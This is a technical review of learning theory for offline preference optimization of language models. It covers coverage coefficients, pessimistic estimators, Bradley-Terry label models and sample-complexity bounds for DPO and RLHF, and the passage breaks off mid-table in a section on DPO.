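# Statistical theory of offline preference optimization and data coverage

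## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons, and what it means for data to cover a policy

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or another model preferred. Training adds no new responses or labels. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Learning theorists want to know when such training yields a good model and how many comparisons it takes. Most of their answers depend on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the trained model would give.

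Ordinary supervised learning mostly avoids this problem. An image classifier with a low error rate on held-out photographs will also have a low error rate on new photographs from the same source, because classifying a picture does not change which pictures come next. Preference training, however, changes which responses the model produces. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a review of how to learn decisions from logged data, note that the policies a learner outputs generally differ from the policy that collected the data. The error can therefore be low on the data but large on the responses that the new policy favours.

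### Prompts, responses and labels

A policy π assigns a probability π(a | x) to each response a to a prompt x. A language model is a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually after fine-tuning on written demonstrations. In the standard setup, a prompt is drawn from some distribution, π_ref generates two responses independently, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. Repeating this n times gives the dataset.

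Most of the theory treats a language model's whole response as a single action, although the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each token could be treated as a separate decision. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, justify the single-action view by noting that the only "state" is the text so far, and that adding a token changes it in a perfectly predictable way. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that their guarantee carries over unchanged to the token-by-token version, where the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

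In real datasets, the two responses in a pair may come from different models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset, where a user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the user preferred GPT-4's answer. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as π_ref, which reduces the mismatch between π_ref and the policy that generated the data but does not remove it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that if π_ref did not generate the pairs, one must compute coverage against the policy that did.

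The labels follow, by assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a true reward r(x, a) that nobody observes, and

P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reward gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

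The rest of this section uses an invented example with one prompt and three possible responses: a plain answer, a thorough one and a padded one. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. An annotator who compares the thorough answer with the plain one picks the thorough one only 57% of the time, so a single label carries little information.

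The aim is to learn a policy π with high expected true reward, J(π). In the example, J(π_ref) = 0.556, and a policy that always gives the thorough answer reaches 0.8. Theorems bound the suboptimality J(π★) − J(π̂) by a small number ε, where π̂ is the learned policy and π★ is a comparator policy, often the best one.

### Two ways to train, and two ways to grade the result

Both standard training methods start from the same objective, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

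J_β(π) = J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form,

π_β(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. It first fits a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function under which the recorded labels are most probable. It then maximizes the objective above, with r̂ in place of r, using a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). Song and colleagues classify RLHF as online because the second stage samples responses from the model being trained, while Huang and colleagues treat it as offline because that stage needs no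 new human labels. The two papers differ here only in terminology.

DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy directly. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response and a⁻ for the other, it minimizes the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log[π(a⁺ | x) / π_ref(a⁺ | x)] − β log[π(a⁻ | x) / π_ref(a⁻ | x)] ).

This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood again, with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), in place of the reward. In the example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy π_β gives the thorough answer about 84% of the time, the plain one about 16%, and the padded one almost never. Its implicit rewards for the thorough and plain answers are 0.143 and −0.157. Neither equals the true reward, but they differ by 0.3, exactly as the true rewards do.

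Papers differ in how they grade what comes out. Huang and colleagues use true reward alone and treat the penalty as a training device. Song and colleagues grade by reward minus the penalty, as does *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), an analysis of decisions with several steps. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| Policy (β = 0.1) | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
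|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Always thorough | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| π_β | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The choice of score also changes how bad a failure can look. If a policy gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces, its KL divergence from π_ref is infinite and its penalized score is minus infinity, even if that response is only slightly worse than the rest. When the score is reward alone, the loss cannot exceed the range of the rewards. The meaning of a theorem about catastrophic failure therefore depends on which score it uses.

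### Density ratios and coverage coefficients

The density ratio π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) measures how much more often a policy gives a response than the reference policy does. By convention 0/0 counts as 0, and any positive number over 0 counts as infinity. There are two common ways to reduce all these ratios to one number. The worst-case coefficient is the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. The average coefficient is

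C(π) = E_π[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)],

the mean ratio over responses drawn from π itself. It equals 1 when π = π_ref, can never exceed the worst-case coefficient, and is, up to scaling and a shift, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies.

For the three responses the coefficients come out as follows.

| Policy | Worst-case ratio | Average coefficient C |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 |
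| Always plain | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Always thorough | 5 | 5 |
| Always padded | 100 | 100 |
| 50% plain, 40% thorough, 10% padded | 10 | 2.12 |

The two columns are equal for any policy that always gives the same response, but they differ for the mixed policy in the last row. That policy gives the padded answer ten times as often as π_ref does, but only a tenth of the time, so its average coefficient is about 2.

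The stronger coverage assumption, all-policy coverage, requires a small coefficient for every policy the learner might output. If the learner may output any policy over the three responses, the relevant coefficient is 100. The weaker assumption, single-policy coverage, requires a small coefficient only for the comparator. The coefficient is 5 if the comparator is "always thorough" and about 3.5 if it is the penalized optimum π_β. This is one reason the choice of score matters for coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, for example, defines its single-policy coefficient for the KL-regularized optimal policy, which stays closer to the reference policy than an unpenalized optimum would.

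With real responses, these ratios can grow quickly because they multiply across tokens. If a policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability 10% higher than π_ref does, its ratio on that response is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. Jiang and Xie call the same compounding in problems with many steps the curse of horizon.

Density ratios can also exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose the true reward depended linearly on one known feature, with value 0 for the plain answer, 3 for the thorough one and −4 for the padded one. Comparisons between plain and thorough answers would then be enough to estimate the slope, which determines the padded answer's reward relative to the other two, however rarely π_ref produces it. Feature-based coverage coefficients account for this. The one that Kim and colleagues use compares how much the features vary in every direction under the target policy and under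 the data, and it never exceeds the worst-case density ratio. This advantage depends on the features determining the reward, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

### How a small training error becomes a large one

Coverage coefficients matter because of one short inequality. Let e(x, a) be the error of a learned reward on a response. Training controls its mean square under π_ref, since π_ref generated the data. The quantity of interest is the mean error under some other policy π. Reweighting by the density ratio turns one average into the other:

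E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π / π_ref) · |e|].

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the mean of a product by the square root of the product of the mean squares, so

E_π[|e|] ≤ √( E_ref[(π / π_ref)²] · E_ref[e²] ).

One of the two factors π / π_ref inside the first average converts it back into an average under π, which makes it exactly C(π). Hence

E_π[|e|] ≤ √( C(π) · E_ref[e²] ).

This is the change-of-measure inequality. Because comparisons give information only about differences in reward, Huang and colleagues apply it to the error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from π_ref. The response from π_ref has the same distribution on both sides of the inequality, so it adds no ratio and C is unchanged.

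Suppose the reward model is exactly right about the plain and thorough answers but gives the padded one a reward of 1.0 instead of its true 0.1. Because the padded answer has probability 0.01 under π_ref, the mean squared error under π_ref is 0.0081, the root mean square is 0.09, and the average error is 0.009. The reward model looks good by all three measures. Under "always padded", the bound is √(100 × 0.0081) = 0.9, which equals the actual error. Under "always thorough", the bound is 0.20, which is more than the actual error of zero but still small enough to be useful.

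A learner that simply maximizes this reward model picks the padded answer, whose true reward is 0.1. The reference policy had 0.556, so training has made the model much worse. This can happen even if the reward model is fit carefully. Fifty comparisons involve 100 responses, and the chance that none of them is the padded answer is 0.99 to the power 100, about 37%. In that case, every reward for the padded answer fits the labels equally well.

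The same inequality shows where the strong coverage assumption comes from. If π̂ maximizes the learned reward over a class of policies that includes the comparator, its estimated reward is at least as high as the comparator's, and the only way it can be worse in truth is through errors in the reward model. This gives

J(π★) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C(π★) + √C(π̂)) · √(mean squared error under π_ref),

where the error is again in reward differences. The comparator's coefficient is harmless, since one can choose to compete with a policy that the data cover well. The other coefficient belongs to the output of training, which nobody knows in advance, and maximization tends to favour responses whose rewards the model overestimates. Without some further device the analyst must assume the worst policy in the class, and that assumption is all-policy coverage. Pessimism, which means valuing a policy lower where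 the data leave its reward uncertain, is the usual device for removing this term.

The factor multiplying the error in the bound depends partly on the proof. Song and colleagues compare a response from the optimal policy directly with a response from the learned one and change measure for both at once. Their bound multiplies the root-mean-square error by the worst-case coefficient. If the coefficient is 100, this gives a factor of 100, whereas comparing each policy separately with π_ref gives at most 10 + 10 = 20.

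### How to read a sample-size bound

Many results in this field take the form "n of order C log|Π| / ε² comparisons suffice", where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. As a reading aid rather than a theorem, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes treating nearly all such bounds as a product of coverage, the complexity of the class, a power of the number of steps, 1/ε², and log(1/δ). The log(1/δ) factor appears because an unlucky dataset may make the guarantee fail, with probability δ. When a whole response counts as one action, there is only one step, so the factor for the number of steps disappears.

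The probability that a particular wrong candidate explains the labels better than the truth falls exponentially with n. Ruling out |Π| candidates therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to log|Π|, and the fitted model's mean squared error is of order log(|Π|/δ) / n. Substituting this into the change-of-measure inequality gives an error of about √(C log(|Π|/δ) / n), and setting that error to ε and solving for n gives the bound. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons needed, doubling C doubles it, and squaring the number of candidate policies also only about doubles it.

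With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 8,400 comparisons when C = 5 and about 168,000 when C = 100. The formula omits constant factors, so these figures are unsuitable for planning a dataset. Huang and colleagues include the constants in their bound, and these multiply the count by roughly a million when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and implicit reward gaps are at most 2. Large policy classes also inflate the count. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion, so the bound, taken literally, would require more comparisons than anyone will ever collect. Such bounds are more useful for comparing methods. If one algorithm's requirement grows with the comparator's coefficient and another's with the worst coefficient in the class, the first requirement is smaller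 for any choice of constants once the worst coefficient is large enough.

The formula relies on two assumptions. One is realizability, which means that the class contains the target. The target is the true reward (up to a shift for each prompt) when fitting a reward model, or the optimal penalized policy when fitting a policy directly. Without realizability, the error does not shrink to zero as n grows, because even the best member of the class is wrong somewhere, and poor coverage can also magnify that mistake.

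Bounded reward is needed because labels determine preference probabilities, which the analysis has to convert back into rewards. The conversion depends on the slope of the logistic function. For rewards between 0 and 1, the slope is at least 1/(2e), about 0.18, a bound that *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses in its proof. An error in a preference probability therefore becomes an error at most 5.4 times as large in the reward difference. For wide gaps, the curve is nearly flat. Annotators prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10, and a hundred comparisons can hardly distinguish the two. Because of this flatness, the error bound of Huang and colleagues includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. The factor is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows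 with its square. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Jiang and Xie warn more generally against treating everything except ε as a constant, since this can hide an exponential factor.

These are all upper bounds, so they do not rule out a better algorithm that avoids the coverage factor. Kim and colleagues proved a minimax lower bound for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. On the hardest problems in this class, no estimator given n pairs drawn from π_ref can have an error in the policy parameters that shrinks faster than √(C/n), where C is the largest feature-based coefficient within a set distance of the target. Changing the loss function cannot remove this limit, because it arises when the reference policy rarely produces the responses needed to identify the target. The choice of algorithm can still affect whether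 the bound depends on the coverage of the comparator alone or of every policy the algorithm might have returned.

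## 2021 to 2023: pessimism and the first guarantees for comparison data

Pessimism came to preference learning from offline reinforcement learning, where the logged data contain a numerical reward for each action instead of a comparison. The simplest such problem is the bandit, which has one situation, several actions ("arms"), and a log of the arms pulled and the reward from each pull. Poor coverage causes serious errors even in this problem, which has no prompts or sequences of decisions.

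### Why the highest estimate is a bad choice

In an invented log of 1,000 pulls, 910 are of arm 1, which always gives a reward of 0.5. The other 90 pulls are of 90 different arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Arm 1 is the best arm, and the log covers it very well. A learner that picks the arm with the highest average reward in the log will still almost certainly miss it, because about 22 of the rare arms will have given a reward of 1 on their only pull. The learner will pick one of those, whose true mean is 0.25.

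*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses arms of this kind to explain a general result. For every sample size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit whose best arm makes up at least 90% of the data and on which the highest-average rule loses almost 0.3 in expectation. The bandit changes with the sample size because, on any fixed bandit, the rare arms eventually get enough pulls for their averages to become accurate. No single sample size is large enough for all bandits.

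In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace the failure to a correlation between the learner's choice of arm and the errors in its estimates, which they call spurious correlation. Each arm's average is unbiased, so an arm chosen without regard to the errors would have an expected error of zero. But the learner picks an arm because its estimate is high, and estimates are often high because the error happens to be positive. Suppose 90 arms all have a true mean of zero, and each was pulled once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Noise alone will make the highest average about 2.5.

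The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each average that shrinks as the arm collects more pulls. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

b(a) = √( log(2A / δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where A is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of times arm a was pulled, and δ is the allowed probability that some average is off by more than its penalty. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded rewards can stray from its mean. The learner then picks the arm with the highest r̂(a) − b(a), its lower confidence bound (LCB). With δ = 0.001, the penalty in the example is 0.08 for arm 1 and 2.46 for an arm pulled once. Arm 1 scores 0.42 and the lucky arms score −1.46. A rare arm would need 18 pulls, all paying 1, to overtake arm 1.

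### Why covering the comparator is enough

The proof takes one line. Suppose every average is within its penalty of the true mean. Let â be the arm with the highest score and a★ the comparator. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a★) − b(a★) ≥ r(a★) − 2b(a★).

The outer inequalities hold because the penalties are at least as large as the errors, and the middle one holds because â has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most 2b(a★). This bound does not depend on the penalty of the chosen arm, so the data need not cover every arm the learner might choose. An arm with a large penalty can still be chosen, but only if its estimate is high enough to make up for the penalty.

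If the comparator makes up a fraction 1/C of the data, it has about n/C pulls, and the loss is at most of order √(C log(A/δ) / n). This guarantee under single-policy coverage applies to any comparator, so it bounds the learner's loss against every well-covered arm, not only the best one. Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for problems with several steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the comparator's path. These are worst-case bounds and can be loose. In the example, the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues allows a loss of 0.23, but the LCB rule picks the best arm and has zero loss.

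For C ≥ 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on √(C/n) by more than a constant factor in the worst case. When C < 2, the best arm makes up more than half the data, and picking the most frequently pulled arm does far better. With C = 1.5 and 100 pulls, its expected loss is at most 0.003, while √(C/n) is 0.12. No choice of δ makes the LCB rule optimal both above and below C = 2. Picking the most frequent arm loses its advantage when there are two or more situations. In that setting, the LCB rule is optimal for every C, up to logarithmic factors. Its error shrinks like 1/n when the data come almost entirely from the best policy and like 1/√n otherwise.

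### From counting pulls to measuring features

Counting how often each response appears doesn't work for a language model, because most responses appear in the data once or never. The learner has to generalize from some responses to others, and the penalty has to reflect how far it can generalize. For numerical rewards that are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues use a penalty that is large for actions whose features point in a direction that is rare in the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends the idea to comparisons.

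In their model, the reward is r(x, a) = ⟨θ★, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ(x, a) is a list of d known features and θ★ is an unknown vector of weights. For a language model, the features could be the activations that remain after removing the last layer, so that fitting the reward means training a new last layer. Each comparison contributes the difference z between the feature vectors of its two responses, and the learner fits the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. The data covariance is

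Σ = (1/n) (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ),

which records how much the compared responses differed in each direction. It defines a way to measure an error Δ = θ̂ − θ★ in the weights:

‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ).

This data-covariance norm has a simple meaning. It is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs in the dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ★‖_Σ ≤ (constant / γ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

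where γ depends on the range of the rewards. (The full statement adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, so that it can be inverted, and a matching term to the bound.) This result requires no coverage assumption, because the norm ignores whatever the data do not cover. If the compared responses differ in length but never in politeness, the estimated weight on politeness can be anything and the error still counts as small.

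### A reward estimate that converges and a policy that fails

Zhu and colleagues use four responses to show what this can do to a policy. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Appearances in n comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

No response uses the third feature, and its weight is included only because the paper requires the weights to sum to zero. All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, so the data determine the second weight well. The estimate of the first weight depends on a single comparison between responses 2 and 3.

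Response 2 has a reward 1 lower than response 3, but under the Bradley-Terry model it is preferred in 27% of comparisons between them. When it is preferred, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the constraints allow, because a larger weight makes that one label more probable. The paper limits the length of the weight vector to 2, so the estimate of the first weight is about 1.36, while the true value is −1. Responses 1 and 2 then have the highest estimated rewards, and a policy that picks the response with the highest estimate loses at least 1. The policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 the dataset contains.

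The reward estimate nevertheless converges in the data-covariance norm. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons depends on it. With 1,000 comparisons, this error contributes 0.075 to the norm, and its contribution shrinks as n grows. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example 100 times at each of several sizes from 10 to 500 comparisons. The reward error fell as the number of comparisons grew, but the greedy policy stayed bad.

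Their pessimistic estimator starts from the set of all weight vectors within the error bound, f, of θ̂. This set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the data measure well and long in the others. The estimator scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set:

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ_π − v⟩ − f · ‖φ_π − v‖_Σ⁻¹.

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a fixed baseline, and the second norm uses the inverse of Σ, so it is large when a policy relies on features that the data hardly vary. The learner returns the policy with the highest score. The same argument as for the bandit, with policies in place of arms, gives

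J(π★) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f · ‖φ_π★ − v‖_Σ⁻¹.

The last factor is a single-policy coverage coefficient built from features. Zhu and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems every method has a loss at least proportional to this coefficient times √(d/n), so the estimator is optimal up to factors that do not depend on the coefficient, d or n.

In the example with 1,000 comparisons and v = 0, the coefficient is about 32 for responses 1 and 2, about 1 for response 4, and 0 for response 3. The penalty rules out responses 1 and 2 whatever the single label was. While f is larger than the estimated second weight, the learner picks response 3 and loses 0.1. Once there is enough data to establish that this weight is positive, it picks response 4, the best one.

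Response 4 never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite. Steier notes that infinite coefficients make reliable improvement impossible without further assumptions, and the linear reward is such an assumption. Response 4 differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so comparing responses 1 and 2 also measures the reward of response 4.

The penalty includes the baseline v because comparisons measure only differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so no number of comparisons between them can determine the weight on the first feature, which they share. With v = 0, the penalty on both responses would be enormous, even though the shared feature does not affect the choice between them. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature from the penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule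 of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Annotators sometimes rank K responses instead of comparing two. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on such rankings, splitting each into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting gives a consistent estimate, but that fitting the whole ranking at once is more precise when n is large. In their simulations, the advantage was larger with rankings of 9 responses than with rankings of 4. Pessimism is necessary with either method because the four-response example is a special case of both.

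### Where the exponential factor comes from

The factor 1/γ in these bounds grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because the logistic curve is so flat at wide gaps. The flatness affects the fit through the second derivative of the loss −log σ(z), which for a reward gap z is

σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1 / (2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

The curvature of the loss is 1/4 for a gap of 0, about 1/150 for a gap of 5, and about 1/22,000 for a gap of 10. Randomness in the labels changes the slope of the loss by an amount of order √(d/n), which moves the minimum by roughly that amount divided by the curvature. The same label noise therefore moves the minimum much farther when the gaps are large.

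The proof does not know which gaps occur in the data, so it uses the smallest curvature that the assumptions allow, and γ is that curvature. If features have length at most L and weights have length at most B, rewards lie between −LB and LB, and gaps can reach 2LB. Then 1/γ is about e^(2LB), and since the number of comparisons grows with 1/γ², it grows like e^(4LB). (The main text of Zhu and colleagues has LB in place of 2LB in the exponent of γ, but the derivation in their appendix gives 2LB.)

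Part of this factor comes from the proof, which combines the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible label noise. No single comparison has both, because the variance of a label equals the curvature. When the reward gap is wide, the label is almost always the same, and both are small. Zhu and colleagues also derive the precision of maximum likelihood for large n, where each comparison is weighted by its curvature at the true rewards. The factor then grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ², and it reaches that level only if the true rewards of the compared responses are far apart.

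Responses of intermediate quality make it much easier to estimate a large quality gap between two responses. If the gap is 10, n direct comparisons give an estimate with a variance of about 22,000/n. If the data also contain nine responses in between, spaced 1 apart, one can split the n comparisons evenly among the ten neighbouring pairs and add up the ten estimated gaps. The variance is then about 510/n, some 43 times smaller.

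Without such intermediate responses, no estimator can measure a wide reward gap with few comparisons. But the learner may not need the gap's size, because the better of two responses is easy to identify when annotators almost always agree. The size matters when the learner must weigh one reward against another, for example when several prompts share the same weights or when a KL penalty penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

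### General reward classes

A fixed list of features is restrictive. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards, but the error bound then contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they note that the pessimistic algorithm may not run directly on a neural network. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for features with FREEHAND, a method that works with any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true one.

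It begins with the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded labels most probable. It then keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. With the right margin, this confidence set contains the true reward with high probability, and all its members predict reward differences well on the kinds of pairs in the data. Finally, the method returns the policy that solves

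max over π, min over r in the set: E_π[r] − E_ref[r],

where the second term is the average reward of a reference distribution. That term plays the same role as the baseline v.

In the three-response example from the previous section, suppose there are enough comparisons to establish that the thorough answer is better than the plain one by 0.3, but none include the padded answer. The confidence set then contains rewards for the padded answer anywhere from 0 to 1. In the worst case over this set, "always thorough" is still 0.23 better than the reference policy, while "always padded" is 0.75 worse, so the max-min rule avoids the padded answer. The reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set, so if the set contains the true reward, the returned policy is at least as good as the reference.

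Zhan and colleagues define coverage through pairs as well. For each reward function in the class, they take its error in the average reward difference between the comparator and the reference distribution, and divide it by the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the pairs in the data. Their coefficient C_r is the largest such ratio, or 0 if none is positive. If it is small, a reward function that fits the data cannot be far wrong about the comparator. The loss is then at most of order

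C_r · κ · √( log(N/δ) / n ),

where N measures the size of the reward class and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve, which brings back the exponential factor. For Bradley-Terry labels and rewards between 0 and R, the number of comparisons grows like e^(2R).

The two responses in a pair may come from different distributions. If one of these distributions is the reference, only the other has to cover the comparator. C_r² is then at most the worst-case density ratio between the comparator and that other distribution. With a linear reward, C_r takes the place of the feature coefficient of Zhu and colleagues, and the bound matches theirs up to logarithmic factors. With an unrestricted reward class, C_r can be as large as the density ratio allows, because nothing learned about one response carries over to another.

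The method is hard to run because scoring a single policy requires finding the worst reward function among all those that fit the data almost as well as r̂. This worst function changes whenever the policy does, and for neural networks both the objective and the constraint are non-convex. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on poor fit, which can be tried in practice, and later methods build such a penalty into the training loss.

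### Comparing whole trajectories

Some comparisons are between two long trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as dialogues or attempts at a task. H is the number of steps in a trajectory. The learner has to infer from a single label which of the many steps were good.

Coverage here can be defined per trajectory or per step. Per-trajectory coverage compares the probabilities of whole trajectories under the comparator and the data. Per-step coverage compares only how often each state-action pair occurs at each step, and its coefficient can be far smaller. Zhan and colleagues construct problems with H steps in which the per-step coefficient is C and the per-trajectory coefficient is C^H. With C = 2 and H = 20, these are 2 and about a million.

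They also prove that per-step coverage does not suffice in their setting. Even when the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, some problems have a small per-step coefficient but leave every algorithm with a constant loss, however many comparisons it receives. A two-step example makes this plausible. Suppose each step offers choices A and B, and the data contain only the trajectories AA and BB, in equal numbers. Each choice occurs half the time at each step, so the per-step coefficient of the trajectory AB is 2. But comparisons of AA with BB reveal only the difference between their total rewards, not how much of it comes from each step, so an algorithm cannot determine whether AB is better than BA.

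More recent results are more favourable, under a different assumption about the data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from one outcome label per trajectory is no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to factors polynomial in H. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine exactly how much harder it is when the labels are numerical. Their algorithm fits hidden per-step rewards to the labels and combines them with pessimism. Up to logarithmic factors, its loss is of order H² √(C/n), where C is the comparator's per-step coefficient.

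They prove a matching lower bound on a chain with one state per step and two actions, where the data cover the best policy well and the learner has no transitions to estimate. Reaching a loss of ε there takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, which they compare with H³/ε² when every step has a reward. Having only one label per trajectory thus multiplies the data needed by H, which is 50 for a task with 50 steps.

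The upper bound extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons between trajectories. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Zhan and colleagues because the two results assume different conditions on the data. Ren and Xie draw both trajectories from a single policy whose choice at each step depends only on the current state. In the two-step example, such a policy would also produce AB and BA, and comparisons among all four trajectories separate the contributions of the two steps. Zhan and colleagues allow choices to be correlated across steps and impose the coverage condition on only one trajectory in each pair.

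The comparison result also depends on constants that describe the preference curve over total rewards from 0 to H. These constants matter for long tasks, although Ren and Xie treat them as fixed. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1 and the curve is the standard logistic, two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10 in total reward, where the curve's slope is only about 1/22,000.

For a single response from a language model, per-step coverage is no easier to satisfy than coverage of whole responses. The state is all the text so far, so the probability of reaching the final state and choosing the last token is the probability of the whole response. The per-step ratio at the last token therefore equals the density ratio of the response. Per-step coverage can be easier to satisfy when different histories lead to the same state, as when different sequences of moves reach the same position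 in a board game.

The reward must also be a sum over steps, or something similar. Ren and Xie prove that if an attempt succeeds only when every step succeeds, a learner may need a number of trajectories that grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even with good per-step coverage. In that case nearly every trajectory in the data fails, and the learner can't tell from a failure which step caused it. With 30 steps, their bound requires about 270 million trajectories to bring the expected loss below 1/8.

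Annotators could instead judge single steps. In the version Zhan and colleagues analyse, annotators compare two actions by the total reward each would lead to if every later decision were optimal. The exponential factor then depends on how much one action can change this reward rather than on the total reward of a trajectory, which can be a large improvement. However, annotators must be able to judge the best continuation, and one of the two actions in each pair must come from a distribution that covers all actions. Zhu and colleagues point out that pessimism is hard to add here, because such labels are informative about the value of acting optimally but not about the value of other policies.

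### Pessimism with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Both of these 2023 analyses evaluate a policy by reward alone, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the final policy picks the response with the highest score. They list this assumption as a limitation, since in practice developers use the reward model to fine-tune an existing model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) addresses it by evaluating policies on reward minus the KL penalty, so the optimal policy can give different responses to the same prompt.

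The offline algorithm in that paper combines pessimism about the reward with the KL penalty. The KL penalty is part of the objective and would remain even if the true reward were known, while the pessimistic correction reflects uncertainty and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The paper also covers online and hybrid training, and reports that practical versions of its algorithms outperformed DPO on the language models of the time.

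## Mid-2024: why DPO needs broader coverage than a reward model with online sampling

DPO makes no pessimistic correction for responses that the data cover poorly. Like RLHF, it relies on the KL penalty to keep the model close to π_ref. Early papers described the two methods as equivalent because they start from the same penalized objective. In June 2024, Song and colleagues proved that this equivalence can fail when coverage is poor. The equivalence holds if DPO's implicit reward is accurate for every response, but training can at best make the reward accurate on average over the responses that π_ref produces. Under that weaker condition, DPO needs all-policy coverage, while a method that fits a bounded reward model and then trains the policy on its own samples can work with less coverage.

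### Different policies with the same DPO loss

Suppose π_ref in the three-response example gives the plain answer 80% of the time, the thorough one 20%, and never the padded one. The true rewards are still 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each comparison, and every informative comparison here is between the plain and thorough answers. Any share of a policy's probability can therefore move to the padded answer without changing the loss, as long as the ratio between the other two stays the same. The three policies below have the same DPO loss.

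| Plain | Thorough | Padded | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
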